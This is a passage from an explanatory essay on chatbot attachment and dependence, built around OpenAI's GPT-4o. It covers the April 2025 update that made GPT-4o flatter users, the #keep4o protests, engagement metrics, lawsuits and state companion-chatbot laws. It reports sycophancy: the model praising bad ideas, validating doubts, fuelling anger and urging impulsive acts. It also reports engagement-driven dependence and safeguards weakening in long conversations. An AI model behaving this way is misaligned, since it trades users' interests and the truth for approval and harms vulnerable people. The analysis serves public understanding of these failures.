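The best argument for the word "addictive" is this gap between liking and wanting. People with addictions often keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it much, and the trial produced a mild version of that in ordinary adults within a month. Addiction doesn't require a drug, as gambling shows. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some people grieve when a companion app changes its chatbot's personality, so distress at losing access also occurs outside experiments.

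Distress at losing a chatbot is not enough to show addiction, since people also feel distress when a friend moves away or a favourite café closes. There is much less evidence that users lose control and continue despite harm, which would make it addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not show a distinct behavioural addiction, or even attachment in the full psychological sense.

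Kirk and colleagues are also cautious about the comparison with addiction. A larger dose of an addictive substance or activity typically makes dependence worse, but their warmest model made people less attached than a moderately warm one. They also found no overall harm to health, and suggest that heavy use may harm people by crowding out better activities. However, they studied the general population, and note that reports of mental health crises point to more serious harm among vulnerable users.

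Researchers could settle the question directly by following people who are trying to cut down and counting how many fail. Zhao and colleagues asked people to stop for two weeks, but anyone who couldn't bear to stop was unlikely to volunteer. On this evidence, "addiction" is too strong a word for most users. It may well be accurate for some of the heaviest users, few of whom took part in these trials.

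## Why did GPT-4o become the test case?

On 25 April 2025, seven months after Murati announced her departure, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so much that the company withdrew it within days. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

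### How the update went wrong

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May 2025, it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which described the training.

In the last stage of training, several "reward signals" score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

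An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put her savings into a café. An honest answer points out that the rent is too high, and a flattering one praises her vision. Each answer gets one score out of 10 from the main signal and another for user approval, and its total is a weighted average of the two.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
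|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

The answers and the user's tastes are the same in both cases, but the flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than about 44%. If three changes each added ten percentage points to approval's weight, together they would raise it from 20% to 50%. Any one of them alone would leave the honest answer ahead, so a team testing them separately would see no problem. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened, though it called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change contributed.

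Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from the ratings that developers pay for. A paid rater has little reason to prefer a reply that calls the user a genius, but the user may like it very much.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, as did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users trying the new version with those of other users. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company relied on the good test results and released the model,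 which it later described as "the wrong call".

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

This partly supports Murati's case for learning from public release, since users found in a weekend what the tests had missed, but they found it because the flattery was absurd. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. This milder version probably matters more for dependence than the notorious one, which was available for only a few days.

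### Removed, restored and retired

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from most ChatGPT accounts. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. At the launch, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, misjudging the audience. Users immediately protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

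Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, discussed the reversal with Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. He said OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because most people find a menu of models confusing, not to save money. It had kept the old models for subscribers to its $200 plan, but hadn't realised how many devoted users were on cheaper plans. He was "surprised by the level of attachment people have about a model". Altman had written that OpenAI had been tracking attachment for about a year. This is compatible with Turley's surprise, which was mainly that people were attached to one particular model rather than to ChatGPT as a whole.

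In September, OpenAI started testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had announced that it would do this whichever model the user had chosen. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. A user who had paid to keep GPT-4o could therefore confide in it and get a reply from a different model.

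OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February 2026, as *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. When it announced the decision on 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring the model because newer ones now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people. If it refers to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025, it would be 800,000. Either way, the percentage probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

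Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software after it left ChatGPT. But according to Wu, on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the developers' version that matched the later ChatGPT model, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o in 2025 couldn't get quite the same model back through developer access.

### Comfort, work and the right to choose

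Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and a post could count towards two categories. Trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship appeared in 37% of these posts, the model's style or the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. A quarter appealed to wider social values, including accessibility. The accessibility argument has some force for a disabled person who has spent months learning to get usable help from one model and may have to start again with a cleverer one.

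*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) looks more closely at the first week of protest. Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and dependence on GPT-4o as a tool in about 13%. One person had lost a creative partner in their business without notice. Another had named the chatbot Rui, and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Some speakers of other languages were attached too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model.

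Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a campaign for rights. Among posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. But the first group had only 31 posts, and people who complain of being forced are likely to talk about rights anyway. The idea is still plausible, because OpenAI gave people no time to prepare in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026, which is short notice for replacing a tool someone works with every day.

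These studies can't show how common such feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, at about ten posts each. People who were happy to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag, and people also express stronger feelings in public than they have in private.

The opposing view is that the protests were themselves a symptom of harmful attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement may lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the more harmful the attachment, the harder it is for the company to correct the model. Heath read Turley some Reddit reactions, including one from a person who said they had lost their "only friend" overnight. Turley said this wasn't something he had wanted to build and called it a "side effect" worth taking seriously.

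The word "only" makes that reaction worrying. But grief doesn't make a preference irrational, and people who relied on GPT-4o for comfort had often also worked out how to do useful things with it. Of the posts in which Wu found personalised help or a shared working history, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. Even if OpenAI was right to withdraw the model, removing it overnight was a bad way to treat people the company suspected of depending on it.

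### Did OpenAI want people to keep coming back?

Three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it didn't measure success by time spent and that less time in the product was often a sign it had worked. Turley told Heath that the company had no "particular incentive" to maximise time spent, because ChatGPT was free and people who liked it subscribed.

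This argument is believable for flat monthly subscriptions, since a subscriber who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a night pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes but costs more to serve. It became weaker in early 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, because longer use gives a company more chances to show them.

But OpenAI also wrote that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. Compulsive users return too. This measure affected the April decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, and four said users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the flattering version.

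OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, a decision Turley said was controversial among staff at the time. Murati was leading the product team by that April, so OpenAI was already counting return visits under her. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't connect her with the decision, and they describe the return rate as an important measure by April 2025, after she had left.

The danger was already known at OpenAI when Murati spoke about it. In 2020, the company's safety and policy researchers looked at Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology, and found distressed users who said they needed their companions to manage depression. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

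After the OpenAI–MIT study linked heavy use with worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers thought of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that the idea was shelved for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. A break reminder is among the mildest safeguards and the easiest to add, so the delay counts against OpenAI even if the study was weak.

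Some of OpenAI's decisions suggest that usage wasn't its only priority. It withdrew the April update even though usage figures were good, and it made GPT-5 less validating. Turley also told Heath that usage was growing when the company brought GPT-4o back, so a decline hadn't forced the decision. But in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

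The evidence fits a company that prefers the versions people come back to and doesn't check carefully enough why they come back. None of the employees quoted in the investigation describes a plan to make people dependent. Murati's phrase "in the wrong way" applies equally to this failure and to a deliberate attempt to hook people.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced the break reminders on 4 August 2025. After a long session, a message asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

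In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. A language model checks whether answers break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5 passed about 51% of the time and the October version 98%, according to OpenAI. The August version scored this low even though many GPT-4o users had found it too cold. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance from the October version than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on mental health conversations in general.

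These tests measure what ChatGPT writes, and a good answer may not change what the user does. In OpenAI's own example, a user says they prefer talking to AI to talking to people, and ChatGPT kindly replies that it can't replace people. It then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier, which would be a sensible question from a counsellor but also encourages the user to keep chatting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that GPT-5 still did poorly in the MIT lab's tests at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots, the problem closest to Murati's warning.

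OpenAI also gave users more control over the chatbot's warmth. By mid-October 2025, Altman believed the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems, and customers could choose a "friendly" personality. Later models added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These options meet the protesters' demand for choice, but they also let the people most likely to want a very affectionate chatbot choose one.

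In 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, to state explicitly that they should support and respect users' real-world relationships. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five values. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values could be reasons for a chatbot not to encourage dependence. But the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and a lonely person may sincerely intend to spend every evening with ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and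 practice, and complained that many of its new examples give little guidance on difficult cases.

### Lawsuits and rules

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crises.

By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had filed theirs in August. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through features such as memory, humanlike mannerisms and constant agreement. In its November response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said he had misused it. The company had earlier acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but that acknowledgment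 did not address why he died.

Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents' claim concerns the ordinary GPT-4o, which OpenAI had revised several times since Murati presented it. They allege that ChatGPT responded dangerously to a boy in crisis and that its design had made him rely on it. These complaints could succeed or fail separately, and only the second is close to what Murati warned about.

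New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human. California requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might be misled into thinking they are. If the operator knows a user is a minor, California also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. California's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which arguably describes a general chatbot with memory.

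The reminders may help children and people who have become confused about what they are talking to. Most of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o already knew it was a machine, so the reminders would have done little for them.
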